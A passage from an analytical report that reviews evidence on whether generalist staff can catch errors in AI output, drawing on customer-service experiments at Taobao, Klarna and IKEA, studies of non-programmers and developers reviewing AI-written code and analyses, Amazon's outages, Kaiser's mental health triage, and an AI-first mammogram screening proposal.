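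When agents used a suggestion, they sent it unedited about four times out of five. The recorded time for deciding whether to use one averaged six to eight seconds, depending on the group, which may be enough for a two-line reply about a refund. In a survey of 834 agents five months later, two thirds said they tended to follow the assistant when they were busy, while only 9% said they did when work was light. The experiment's logs don't support this, as agents used suggestions slightly less often when they had more chats open.

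### Taking over from the AI

Later in 2024, Taobao tested an AI that conducted chats itself. Wang and colleagues analysed an experiment in which 302 workers supervised this AI for 17 days in August while also answering other customers. A control group of 345 workers handled all their chats themselves. Both groups were remote gig workers, who had been in the job for about a year on average.

The test of supervision was smaller than the full data set of 680,676 chats, because the AI took on only 11,507 of them, under 2%. The total seems to include chats from the two weeks before the trial, and Taobao considered fewer than one chat in ten standard enough for the AI.

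For the kinds of chat the AI could take on, supervised AI was about 15% faster than workers alone, but customers rated it 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. In their main analysis, which used daily data, Wang and colleagues found no clear change in how many customers came back with the same problem within seven days. When they used hourly data instead, they found an increase of 2.5 percentage points, so the AI may have solved slightly fewer problems.

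The chats that supervisors handled personally improved a little, with customer ratings 0.09 points higher than the control group's and chats about 2% shorter. With the AI doing part of the work, the supervisors switched away from these customers less often. Across all chats, service became about 3% faster with no clear change in quality. That is a reasonable result for the company, even though the customers who got the AI were less happy.

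Two algorithms helped supervisors decide when to step in. One checked the customer's messages for signs of frustration, and the other checked for requests beyond the AI's abilities. When either found a problem, the system handed the chat to the worker. Workers could also take over on their own judgement. To see how well takeovers worked, Wang and colleagues matched each AI chat with a similar one that a control worker had handled from start to finish.

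| What happened in the AI chat | Share of AI chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm flagged a request beyond the AI's abilities | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Algorithm flagged a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 percentage points | −0.93 |
| Worker decided to take over | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 percentage points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
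| Nobody took over | 35.0% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

The durations in the table are the paper's logarithmic coefficients converted into ordinary percentages, so they differ from the figures in the paper's text, which describes chats without a takeover as 64.6% shorter.

The first row shows the best result for human supervision. When the AI reached its limits and the system called in a competent worker, the customer ended up about as satisfied as if a person had handled everything, though it took longer. The worker had to be able to solve the problem, so the result doesn't carry over to a generalist who would have to pass it on.

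Takeovers worked much worse with frustrated customers. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the paper's authors, says in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that a takeover may not work at all once a customer feels strongly negative. One reason is that these takeovers came late in the chat. Another, according to the paper, is that workers made less effort because they thought the chat was already lost. They sent about nine messages after taking over, versus about ten in other takeovers, and were less likely to offer explanations or follow up on their own initiative. They showed just as much empathy, as scored by a language model.

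Lu's conclusion is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates how badly the workers did. The algorithm flagged these chats because the customers were already unhappy. Their matches in the control group started with similar problems and moods, but many presumably never became frustrated. Ratings would therefore be lower in the flagged group even if every worker had handled the takeover perfectly. One fewer message is also a small difference in effort.

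The same problem affects the argument for stepping in early. Chats that workers chose to take over went better than those the algorithm flagged for frustration, and Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to timing. Workers may also have chosen chats that were easier to save. A proper test would randomly vary how soon the system alerts the worker. Until someone runs one, stepping in early is a sensible bet, since it can at least prevent some of the AI's wrong replies from reaching the customer.

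Pay may also have mattered. Workers earned a quality bonus on chats that only people could handle, but Taobao seems to have paid for the kind of chat the AI handled by volume alone. A supervisor with several chats open therefore had a financial reason to attend to the customers in the human-only chats first. This could have made supervisors slower to notice trouble, but it can't explain why some takeovers went better than others, because the same pay applied to all of them.

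Workers started only 19% of the takeovers and the algorithms prompted the rest, so supervising the AI mostly meant responding to alarms. A wrong reply that triggered no alarm could easily get through, as can happen when experts see only flagged cases. For example, a customer who believes that a wrong refund is correct has no reason to sound frustrated, so an alarm based on frustration would miss the error.

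For the same reason, repeat contacts are a poor substitute for counting errors. Some customers also come back for reasons unrelated to the AI. Across the dataset, 43% of chats led to another contact about the same problem within a week. In the chats where nobody took over, customers didn't come back more often than usual, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the low ratings reflect the AI's manner rather than its answers. They may be right, but someone would have to check the answers to confirm it.

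Alibaba could measure the detection rate from its existing records by having experienced agents check a sample of the AI's chats, then comparing their verdicts with the supervisors' takeovers. Wang and colleagues had a language model score thousands of chats for the worker's empathy and initiative, so a much smaller check of the AI's accuracy seems feasible.

Both Alibaba experiments used AI from 2024. Current models would make fewer mistakes and probably annoy fewer customers, so the figures for ratings and speed are out of date. But a reply will probably still be hard to repair after the customer has read it.

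### Klarna and IKEA

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, is the best-known case of a company replacing customer service agents with AI. In early 2024 it launched an assistant that used OpenAI's technology, and soon claimed that the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents (Fortune, 2024).

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting human agents again. Many headlines treated this as the end of the experiment, but Siemiatkowski denied it within days and said the AI was getting more customer service work, according to OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*. Later that year, press reports said Klarna was moving staff from marketing, engineering and legal work into customer support.

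An engineer or lawyer who moves into support is a beginner at that job, however senior they were before. They may know the product well, which helps. But the reports were about staff who were to answer customers, so the episode is evidence that Klarna needed more people, and we can learn little from it about how well such people would check an AI's replies.

By November 2025, Klarna claimed that the assistant did the work of 853 agents and had saved about $60 million (CXM, 2025). The company also said that customers were as satisfied with the AI as with human agents. An analyst quoted by CX Dive disagreed, saying that customers complained of generic answers and that the AI couldn't handle more complicated questions.

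If Klarna's AI gets the easy questions and people get the hard ones, equal customer satisfaction doesn't mean equal skill, because easy questions should produce happier customers. Taobao's experiment avoided this problem by comparing AI and human workers on the same kinds of chat, and the AI's ratings were clearly lower. Klarna hasn't published a comparison like that. Its figure of 853 agents measures the volume of work, not the accuracy of the answers.

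In a February 2026 interview covered by CX Dive, Siemiatkowski said that the AI answers easy questions and that human help is a "VIP experience". Klarna was recruiting some of its agents from among its customers, who could work when they liked, as Uber drivers do. CX Foundation (2026) reported that he also said nobody at Klarna had lost their job to the AI, because the company had cut outsourcing and left vacancies unfilled. That may be accurate for Klarna's own employees, but it leaves out the people who worked for its contractors. Fortune (2026) reported that he expected the workforce to shrink from 3,000 to fewer than 2,000 by 2030, again without layoffs.

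Klarna kept the AI, admitted that quality had suffered and added people for the cases that the AI handled badly, so Tuck School of Business oversimplifies when it says that Klarna tried AI and went back to people. Klarna resembles the employers that have rehired after cutting staff, except that its new agents may have less experience than its old ones.

Ingka Group, which runs most IKEA stores, introduced a chatbot called Billie in 2021. Reuters reported in June 2023 that Billie had handled 47% of customers' queries to Ingka's call centres over two years, and that Ingka had trained 8,500 call-centre workers as interior design advisers in the same period. Customers could consult the advisers remotely, and sales through that channel came to €1.3 billion in the 2022 financial year.

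This was clearly better for the workers than losing their jobs, and IKEA kept people who knew its products and customers and whom it could call on if the chatbot did badly. But a former call-centre worker who now plans kitchens isn't checking the chatbot's answers. Billie was also an older kind of system than the ones at Klarna and Taobao. Like Klarna's figures, the 47% covers all the queries the chatbot handled, including any it answered wrongly.

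## Can people who do not program check AI-written code and analyses?

Software teams had a formal checking procedure long before AI. To change a product, a programmer edits a separate copy of its code, called a branch. The programmer then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change into the shared version. The pull request shows a "diff", a line-by-line record of what the change adds and removes. Automated tests run the code and compare the results with what the team expects. A colleague then reads the diff and approves it or asks for corrections. After approval, the author merges the change and the team releases it. If something breaks, the team can go back to the old version.

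Tests catch only the failures that somebody anticipated. A colleague reviews the code to catch other problems, such as a missing security check or a method that will fail once the product has more customers. Spotting these problems takes knowledge of the work that a generalist reviewer lacks.

### When designers and product managers write the code

AI lets people who can't program open pull requests. In *When non-devs open PRs*, the engineering manager Anton Zaides (2026) describes several months of this. A designer on the team used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to produce a 10,000-line pull request. It contained some wording and styling changes, plus a large new feature that needed work on the company's servers. Claude had "mocked" the server part, meaning it had written stand-ins for the real system. A mocked feature can look finished on the screen, and the designer didn't realise there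 was a problem.

Other changes are much safer because anyone can see whether they worked, such as whether a button is the right colour or a sentence reads as intended. Zaides wants to limit non-programmers to changes in wording, changes in appearance that don't affect the program's logic, and changes to AI prompts, provided that whoever makes the change tests the results. This can work well. A user researcher with no coding experience built a landing page for a new product almost alone, while Zaides helped connect it to the sign-in system and looked over the pull requests.

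A non-programmer can see that a button changed but can't tell whether anything else did. Someone has to read the diff to check that, and even engineers miss things. Zaides reviewed a non-engineer's pull request and missed that it changed something it shouldn't have, then noticed the problem in the monitoring after release and fixed it.

Non-programmers on this team write code and check it first, but engineers still approve it. At first the designer posted pull requests in a chat channel for any willing engineer to review, and most were forgotten. Zaides now pairs each non-programmer with one engineer. The whole team is responsible if the code breaks at night, though Zaides doesn't consider the question of responsibility settled. This evidence comes from one small team, and Linear, which sells project-tracking software, sponsored the article and supplied its statistics.

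Often no engineer reviews the small scripts that office workers get from a chatbot and run themselves. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini for three scripts each: one to collect prices from a website, one to send emails from a template and one to sort files into folders. They report security weaknesses in all nine. One weakness was that a script would fetch any web address it was given, which could expose pages inside the company's network.

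An AI tool reviewed the nine scripts and was told to list no more than five problems in each. It listed 45, the maximum, and these range from unused code to serious flaws, so the count is less informative than it looks. The result is still a good reason to have someone check such scripts, but Kahn and Hastings didn't test whether an office worker would have noticed any of the problems.

### How many non-programmers submit code

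The best figures come from Linear's *AI usage patterns in software teams* (2026), which reports the share of users in each kind of job who had attached a pull request to their work in the previous 30 days.

| Job | June 2024 | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product managers | 3% | 3% | 10% |
| Designers | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| Sales and marketing | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Founders | 11% | 12% | 23% |
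| Engineers | 20% | 22% | 34% |

The figures cover only Linear's paying customers and the code repositories those customers have connected to its software, so Linear treats them as minimums. They must miss a lot, since only a third of the engineers appear in them. Part of the rise may come from customers connecting more repositories. But that should affect every job about equally, and the engineers' share grew by a factor of 1.7 while the product managers' share more than tripled.

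Linear counts a pull request when someone opens it, whether or not the team merges it. It doesn't report who approved the code or whether AI wrote it. Non-engineers at these companies clearly submit code more commonly than they used to, but the figures don't show whether they have begun to approve it. Total pull requests per team have also doubled in two years, which leaves engineers with more to review.

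Non-programmers probably use AI for data analysis more often than for changing a product. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, report that 18 of 26 marketing and sales professionals used tools such as ChatGPT daily or weekly to analyse data. These people already worked with data regularly, so the share among all office workers is presumably lower. The AI often writes and runs code that the user never sees, and the result can be used in a decision without a review step like a pull request.

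### Marketing professionals look for mistakes

Virk and Liu tested whether people with no professional experience of programming or data science can tell when an analysis is wrong. They recruited ten such people, all with degrees, who worked in marketing, sales or business development. These participants were domain experts in marketing who reviewed data analysis as generalists.

Each participant judged eight AI analyses of 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from a fictional TV company. The AI model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote and ran code for each analysis, then explained its methods and results in plain language. Participants saw only the explanation. Virk and Liu had corrected it wherever it didn't match the code, so participants had to judge only the approach.

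The conditions favoured careful checking. A highlighted note on every task warned that the AI often made mistakes and that some might be hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before they judged it. The three who did best earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay.

Even so, all ten missed some flaws that could have led to bad decisions, and no flaw was reported by all of them. Many were found by only one of them. The table gives four examples.

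| Task for the AI | Flaw | Knowledge that could reveal it | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add variables that help to predict sales | Left out useful ones, such as the delayed effect of marketing | Data science or marketing | Nobody |
| Find the settings that maximise sales | Tried only values the company had used before | General reasoning | Nobody |
| Find the gain from the best price between $800 and $1,200 | Tested only $1,000 | Data science or general reasoning | 5 of 10 |
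| Explain sudden peaks in sales | Ignored holidays | Marketing | A minority |

In the price task, the AI had to estimate how far sales would rise above their average if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. It already had a model that predicted sales from the price and other factors, but it ran the model only at $1,000. It should have run the model at many prices across the range, perhaps every $10, and compared the highest predicted sales with the average.

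Nothing showed that $1,000 was the best price, though the prediction for that price may have been good. If the model would have predicted higher sales at $850, the company would never have found out. Half of the participants missed this, although they needed no statistics to notice that the question was about a range of prices and the explanation covered only one.

The missing holidays are more worrying because marketing people know about seasonal sales. Virk and Liu think people struggle to apply what they know in an unfamiliar technical setting. The flaw is also an omission, and participants overlooked omissions more often than explicit mistakes.

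Some of the flaws are debatable. The AI was told to maximise sales while staying "within reasonable ranges", and it kept to values from the company's past. Virk and Liu count this as a flaw because spending more on advertising than ever before is an obvious strategy. But keeping to past values is a fair reading of the instruction, and a cautious analyst might prefer it, since a model's predictions become less reliable outside the range of the data it was fitted to.

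Participants also raised false alarms. One wanted to use more of the data for testing a model than for building it, which is the reverse of normal practice. Virk and Liu don't report how common such mistakes were, so we can't calculate a false alarm rate.

Participants could sometimes criticise technical material sensibly. A chief marketing officer complained about one analysis that "we're just supposed to trust the results". The complaint was fair, because the AI had measured its model's accuracy by the average squared difference between predicted and actual sales, which was about 134 million. The square root gives a typical error of about 11,600 in the original units, and even that means little without comparing it with normal sales.

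### Clearer explanations

In a second survey, Virk and Liu tried to make the flaws easier to see. Eighteen participants judged new AI answers to the same eight tasks. For four tasks, each participant saw an explanation that set out the AI's decisions as separate steps. For the other four, the explanation also listed two alternatives to each decision, such as another way to measure a model's accuracy. Which four tasks had the alternatives varied between participants, so nine people saw each version of each task.

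When the explanation had clear steps, 8 of 9 participants noticed that the AI had tested only one price, compared with 5 of 10 in the first survey. When it also included technical alternatives, only 4 of 9 noticed. The extra material may have made a simple flaw harder to notice, and two participants complained that the alternatives were too technical. On four other tasks, however, the people who saw alternatives found the most flaws.

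These samples are too small to settle much. Even if the layout made no difference, gaps as large as 8 of 9 against 5 of 10, or 8 of 9 against 4 of 9, would arise by chance about one time in seven. The first survey also used different AI answers. Still, setting out the steps clearly takes very little effort, so it seems worth doing.

Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and current models would probably avoid many of these mistakes. Fewer errors should then reach a reviewer, but reviewers wouldn't necessarily catch a larger share of them. The remaining errors could well be harder to spot than a single price.

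A bigger limitation is that no data scientists took the same test. The marketing professionals missed a lot, but we don't know how much more they missed than experts would have. Virk and Liu acknowledge that the marketing professionals might also do better with their own company's figures. But they might do worse at work because nobody would warn them before each task or make sure that the AI had described its code correctly.

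### Do programmers check more?

In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) compared programmers with non-programmers directly, but relied on what participants said they do. They surveyed 54 non-developers, 54 novices and 54 professionals who practise vibe coding, which means describing software in ordinary language, running what the AI produces and asking again if it fails.

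The three groups tended to agree that AI-written code was useful for prototypes but often flawed, though they differed in how they handled it. About 45% of the professionals said they always check the code before using it, and the only people who said they never check were non-developers. Non-developers were also more likely to give up on debugging because they couldn't understand the code. Telling non-programmers that AI makes mistakes is unlikely to help much, because most of them seem to know already, and Virk and Liu's participants missed flaws despite repeated warnings.

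Fawzy and colleagues then used a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant, to find what explained the difference in checking. Each step up the scale of weekly hours spent coding without AI raised the odds of more frequent checking by about 15%. Once the model included these hours, being in the professional group had no clear effect.

Fawzy and colleagues conclude that coding practice matters more than the group someone belongs to. If so, programmers who stop writing code may also start checking less. But the estimate for professionals was very imprecise. Among people with equal coding practice, professionals' odds of more frequent checking could have been anywhere from 17% lower than non-developers' odds to more than twice as high. The groupings were also uncertain, because 25 of the 96 people whose earlier answers the researchers could trace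 had described their experience differently about a month before.

The survey also has no measure of errors caught, and someone who always checks may still miss most of them.

### What programmers miss

In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers about security, then watched 14 of them do a coding task with an AI assistant, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt, although they had just been discussing it. Only two found security problems that the task hadn't pointed out.

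One developer with about two years' experience asked the AI to write the part of a website that lets users update their profiles. When someone logs in, a website normally keeps a secure record, called a session, of who they are. The AI's code took the user's identity from the update request instead of from the session. The request comes from the user's own computer and the user can alter it, so an attacker could put someone else's ID in it and change that person's profile.

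This code works for every honest user, so it would pass any test of normal updates only. Its flaw is that it doesn't check whether the person sending the request owns the profile. The developer saw the flaw immediately.

Bappy and colleagues stress that more senior developers missed this flaw, but the contrast is weaker than it sounds because the most experienced participant had only five years in the profession and the developer who caught the flaw had a mid-level job. Only six people attempted the profile task. Of the five who caught no such problem, three had four or five years' experience and two had one year.

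In the other success, a developer with three years' experience fixed a bug and then asked the AI whether any security concerns remained. The AI mentioned attacks that flood a server with requests, which the developer admitted not having thought of. A non-programmer could ask the same question but would struggle to judge the answer.

Bappy and colleagues conclude that specific security knowledge and the habit of checking matter more than years of experience, but two successes are too few to establish this. The 12 failures are better evidence that being able to program isn't enough, although low stakes may explain some of them. One participant who was satisfied with the AI's code said he wouldn't have accepted it in his real job.

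### Judging a patch by its label

*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) compared 79 master's students with 14 professionals. Each participant saw two patches, or proposed repairs, for each of four real security holes in published software and chose the better one. AI models had written all the patches, and every patch had passed the relevant tests and the researchers' own review. The experiment therefore measures which correct patch people prefer and can't show whether they would catch a bad one.

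After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a human had written one patch and AI the other, then let them change their minds. Students abandoned their choice 19% of the time when told that AI had written it, and 6% when told that a human had. Professionals switched 7% of the time in both cases.

The students' behaviour can produce false alarms, since they turned against sound work because of its label. The professionals seem to have judged the code itself. But 7% is only two switches out of 28 in each case, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate bias among the professionals.

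Professionals mentioned security in 27% of their explanations, compared with 49% for students, and paid more attention to good coding practice. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals assumed the patches were secure because they knew the tests had passed. That assumption was correct here, but it would be risky in a real review, where the reviewer is supposed to catch what the tests miss.

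Some participants had hardly read the code. The researchers discarded 26 of the 119 responses they had permission to use because those participants failed most of the simple questions about it, such as what a newly added piece of code was called. All 14 professionals passed this check.

### Seniority, programming skill or specific knowledge?

A code reviewer probably needs enough programming skill to follow the change and enough specific knowledge to notice what is missing from it. Seniority should help only as far as it brings that knowledge. Subject knowledge alone may not be enough, since most of the marketing professionals in Virk and Liu's study didn't notice that the analysis of sales peaks ignored holidays.

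None of these studies separates the effects of programming skill, security training and seniority. Researchers could do so by removing the same security check from a set of pull requests and giving them to non-programmers, programmers without security training and programmers with it. Including junior and senior people in both groups of programmers would show whether seniority helps. Until someone does this, employers have little basis for assuming that a senior job title makes someone a good reviewer.

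### Amazon's outages

In March 2026, Amazon reportedly planned to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes. Its shopping site had suffered four serious incidents in a week, including one that kept customers from checking out or seeing prices for about six hours. The Financial Times reported that the company had called engineers to a meeting about the outages. According to the story, which Ars Technica carried as *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), a briefing note mentioned "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents".

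The note also contained a rule that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change, according to *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a copy of the newspaper's report posted to a mailing list. The report attributes this to Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the technology behind Amazon's shops.

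In a public statement, Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, reports that Amazon also told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior approval for AI-assisted changes.

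The public evidence doesn't establish whether the rule existed. Treadwell may have announced something that Amazon never put into force, or the newspaper may have misunderstood the note. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the meeting, and that the later one no longer mentioned AI-assisted changes. The earlier version shows that somebody at Amazon initially thought AI had played a part in several incidents, but it's unclear whether Amazon removed the reference because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing.

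Amazon seems to have tightened its checks. Roytburg cites documents obtained by CNBC in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes this as a temporary measure covering about 335 systems.

Amazon describes the cause of the wiki incident as "unrelated to AI", but it also says that the engineer acted on an AI tool's bad advice. Amazon seems to mean that its systems should have contained the damage from one person's mistake. That is reasonable, but the advice still contributed to the mistake.

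Everyone in this episode was an engineer, so it offers no direct evidence about generalist reviewers. It does suggest that approval by senior staff has limits. The reported rule might well have covered the wiki incident, since the engineer had help from AI, even if it wrote none of the code. But a senior colleague would probably have needed to know that the wiki was out of date, or how the system really worked, to see that the advice was wrong. A junior engineer who worked on that system every day might have known this even if a senior engineer from another team did not.

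## Where has medical work moved from specialists to AI checked by less qualified staff?

Kaiser Permanente, a health insurer and care provider, has taken much of its mental health triage in California away from therapists. Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care and what kind. A licensed clinician used to do this in a 10- to 15-minute phone call. According to the therapists' union, an operator with no clinical licence now reads questions from a script, or the patient fills in an online questionnaire that Kaiser calls an e-visit.

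The therapist Ilana Marcucci-Morris lost her triage duties in May 2025, according to NPR's *AI in the mental health care workforce is met with fear, pushback*, but the change began earlier and came in stages. The National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW) describes those stages in complaints to the Department of Managed Health Care, California's health plan regulator. The union complained about Southern California in April 2025 (NUHW, 2025), Northern California's phone line in July 2025 (NUHW, 2025), and the e-visit in July 2026 (NUHW, 2026). The table gives the union's account.

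| Route | Began | What determines the referral | What the operator does | Clinician's check before the referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, Southern California | 2019 | Software that scores the caller's answers | Enters the answers and books what the software prompts | None in most cases |
| Phone, Northern California | January 2024 | A script of one to four questions | Asks the questions and books according to the answers | Only if the caller reports thoughts of harming themselves or others |
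| E-visit, Northern California | Late 2023 | Automatic scoring of a questionnaire | No operator | Disputed |

### Do the operators check the software?

In Southern California, call center clerks apply the software's output and don't review it. A Kaiser slide that NUHW reproduces describes an algorithm that works out how severe the patient's condition is and "prompts call center agent to book with the appropriate provider". Training slides from November 2024 list which services clerks should offer after each result, and don't seem to include a step for questioning it. According to the union, Kaiser's defence is that the clerks only ask yes-or-no questions and don't perform triage. If that's right, they don't review the software's decisions either.

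The Northern California operators have even less to review. The union has said that they use an algorithm. The scripts in its 2025 complaint are algorithms in the broad sense, since they are lists of questions in which each answer determines the next question, but nothing public shows that AI is involved. The operators have a little discretion in that they can, according to a manager's message, book an urgent appointment if a patient reports feeling worse or asks for one.

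Kaiser has replaced domain experts, but nobody asked the operators to look for AI errors, so they aren't generalist reviewers and the case doesn't show how well such reviewers catch errors. The first person able to notice a bad referral is usually the therapist at the patient's first appointment. Marcucci-Morris says she typically sees patients about two weeks after triage. This expert check comes late, and it misses patients who are sent to a self-care app and never book an appointment.

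### What the therapists reported

The most serious case NUHW describes comes from a form a therapist filed in March 2025. A new patient had phoned Kaiser soon after attempting suicide. The script included a question about thoughts of self-harm "currently or in the last 5 days". The attempt was earlier than that, and the patient answered no. The operator booked a routine appointment more than a week away. When the patient arrived, the therapist found active suicidal thoughts and arranged emergency hospital admission that day.

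As far as the union's account shows, the operator followed the script correctly, and the script was at fault. Kaiser could correct the five-day limit without bringing back any therapists. But a trained clinician would probably have asked more questions whatever the first answer was, and might have noticed something in the patient's voice. A better script can't fully replace that, because its author would have to anticipate what each caller will leave out.

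Therapists reported more than 70 cases of harmful or unsuitable triage in Northern California between January and July 2025. In some cases, operators missed a patient's addiction and booked ordinary therapy. In others, they sent severely ill patients to outside companies that treat only mild or moderate conditions, and the companies sent them back. The union's Southern California complaint describes patients with active suicidal thoughts who got routine appointments in a programme for milder conditions.

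These reports show that bad referrals happened, but not how often. The union says the Northern California system triages thousands of people a week. If that means at least 2,000, the 70 cases reported in 28 weeks amount to at most one in 800 patients, but therapists reported only the cases they happened to see and chose to write up. Nobody has published a comparable figure for the licensed clinicians, who must also have misjudged some callers. Kaiser could calculate an error rate for both systems by comparing each triage decision with what the therapist found at the first appointment.

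The witnesses are also union members in a contract dispute, though some of their evidence is stronger than that suggests because the March 2025 form went to management at the time. The closest to an independent finding is a regulator's report from February 2025, which both 2025 complaints quote. It found that Kaiser had failed to show enough oversight to ensure that patients were properly screened for suicide risk. The finding is about Kaiser's quality checks in general and doesn't single out the operators.

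There is a reasonable case for Kaiser's change. Kaiser has largely blamed its past delays on a shortage of providers, and a therapist who isn't answering the phone can treat patients. At 2,000 calls a week and about 12 minutes a call, the change would free roughly 400 clinician hours a week. Whether patients benefit depends on how many of those hours went into treatment and how many hours therapists now lose to appointments with people who should have gone elsewhere.

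### The e-visit

The e-visit combines questions from two standard questionnaires, one on depression (the PHQ-9) and one on anxiety (the GAD-7). For its 2026 complaint, NUHW gathered four completed e-visits, each with a different level of symptoms.

| Depression score (of 24) | Anxiety score (of 21) | What the e-visit offered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Stress support, self-care apps, classes, or contacting the local clinic |
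| 7 | 7 | Virtual therapy with an outside company |
| 14 | 13 | Virtual therapy with the same company |
| 24 | 21 | Virtual therapy with another outside company, or therapy at Kaiser |

The last patient had the highest possible score on every question, and the e-visit still didn't show how soon they should see someone. It also had no question about suicide. Of the nine questions in the standard depression questionnaire, Kaiser left out the one about thoughts of death or self-harm. Researchers do use an eight-question version without it. The e-visit's opening page has instructions for people with such thoughts to phone their clinic instead, but that leaves the most important triage decision to the patient. Marcucci-Morris told CalMatters that people with depression commonly play down their symptoms.

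Kaiser and the union disagree about whether a clinician sees patients' answers. In a December 2025 article, Kaiser wrote that a health care professional reviews them and that the patient gets a reply within four hours. The union's screenshots show recommendations arriving within seconds, too fast for anyone to have read the answers. Both accounts could be true if the review comes afterwards. Kaiser's article covers e-visits for about 30 health concerns, so it may not describe this one accurately. A review after an automatic referral works only if the reviewer can reach patients who have already booked something unsuitable or given up, and Kaiser hasn't explained how that would happen.

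### Kaiser's answer and the dispute since

Up to 2,400 Kaiser therapists and other mental health staff in Northern California went on strike for one day on 18 March 2026 (KQED, *Northern California Kaiser therapists hold 1-day strike over AI, patient care concerns*, 2026). They objected to the new triage system, and their union wanted a promise that AI wouldn't replace them. Kaiser replied that AI makes no medical or care decisions at the company, and that the company had never had a "reduction-in-force" of mental health clinicians in the region. One striker, Harimandir Khalsa, said her triage team in Walnut Creek had shrunk by two thirds. *Mental Health Workers Say Algorithmic Triage Is Hurting Patients* (Romeo, 2026) reports that it went from nine people to three. Kaiser's and Khalsa's statements can both be accurate, because Kaiser can move triage clinicians to other duties without dismissing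 them.

Kaiser's statement about AI may be accurate too. Adding up questionnaire scores doesn't require AI, and Kaiser told NPR that it was evaluating a tool from the AI company Limbic but not using it. But the union's main objection is that no clinician decides, and a simple scoring rule can leave the clinician out just as completely as an advanced model can. Kaiser also says that licensed professionals still make the clinical decisions, which is true only if sending someone to an app, or giving them a routine appointment instead of an urgent one, doesn't count as a clinical decision.

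San Francisco's Board of Supervisors held a hearing on Kaiser's use of AI in mental health care on 21 July 2026. The city has a direct interest because it and other local public employers paid Kaiser $508 million in premiums the year before, according to KQED's *‘Unacceptable’: San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser’s Approach to AI in Mental Health*. Kaiser didn't attend, and Supervisor Chyanne Chen said many of her questions went unanswered. Kaiser said in a written statement that it trains clerical staff to pass emergencies to clinicians, and that every e-visit screen shows a phone number for reaching a live person. By early September, the board had adopted a nonbinding resolution urging Kaiser to limit its use of AI in mental health care (Gokhale, 2026, *San Francisco supervisors call on Kaiser to limit use of AI*).

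The regulator told CalMatters in July 2026 that it was investigating the e-visit complaint, and it had earlier confirmed that it was investigating triage by unlicensed staff. It doesn't appear to have announced a ruling on either. According to Kaiser Permanente (2026), the contract talks went to mediation after the union rejected Kaiser's proposal on AI, and sessions were planned for 11 to 14 August. No settlement seems to have been made public.

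Kaiser reached two earlier settlements over delayed or denied mental health care. It agreed in 2023 to pay a $50 million fine and invest $150 million in its services, and in February 2026 to pay at least $31 million in penalties and refunds to patients. Neither settlement decided whether operators or software may do triage. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* covers a separate agreement on AI between Kaiser and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which doesn't settle the therapists' dispute.

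### A proposal for mammograms in New York

New York's public hospitals have so far only discussed replacing specialists. Mitchell Katz, who runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, told a panel on 25 March 2026 that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" for mammograms and X-rays if regulators allowed it (Radiology Business, *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*). The AI would read every breast screening image first, and radiologists would look only at those it marked as abnormal. Katz expects major savings and better access to screening. The head of a small Brooklyn hospital with little money agreed, calling the idea a "game-changer".

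As in any arrangement where experts see only flagged cases, the radiologists could correct the AI's false alarms but would never see the cancers it missed. They therefore can't raise the share of cancers found above what the AI finds alone, and they lower it whenever they wrongly clear a cancer the AI flagged.

Another panellist, David Lubarsky, who runs the Westchester Medical Center network north of the city, offered a figure in the plan's favour. He said that for women not at high risk, a negative result from the AI his hospitals use is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. He also said the AI was better than human beings. The report of the panel cites no study for either claim, and the figure does not cover high-risk women or X-rays.

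Even if it is correct, the figure doesn't give the share of cancers the AI detects. Most women who come for screening don't have breast cancer, so nearly all negative results would be right even from a poor system. If 50 of every 10,000 women have cancer, a system that called every mammogram normal would be wrong only 50 times in 10,000. Suppose the AI calls 9,000 of those 10,000 mammograms normal, and three in every 10,000 normal results are wrong. It then misses about 2.7 cancers and finds about 95% of them, which is very good. If only 10 of the women have cancer, the same number of misses means it finds 73%.

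The AI should be compared with radiologists, who also miss cancers. If they miss more than the AI does in the same women, letting the AI read alone could save lives as well as money. Mohammed Suhail, a San Diego radiologist, told Radiology Business that AI-only readings would immediately cause harm and death, but neither he nor Lubarsky gave such a comparison.

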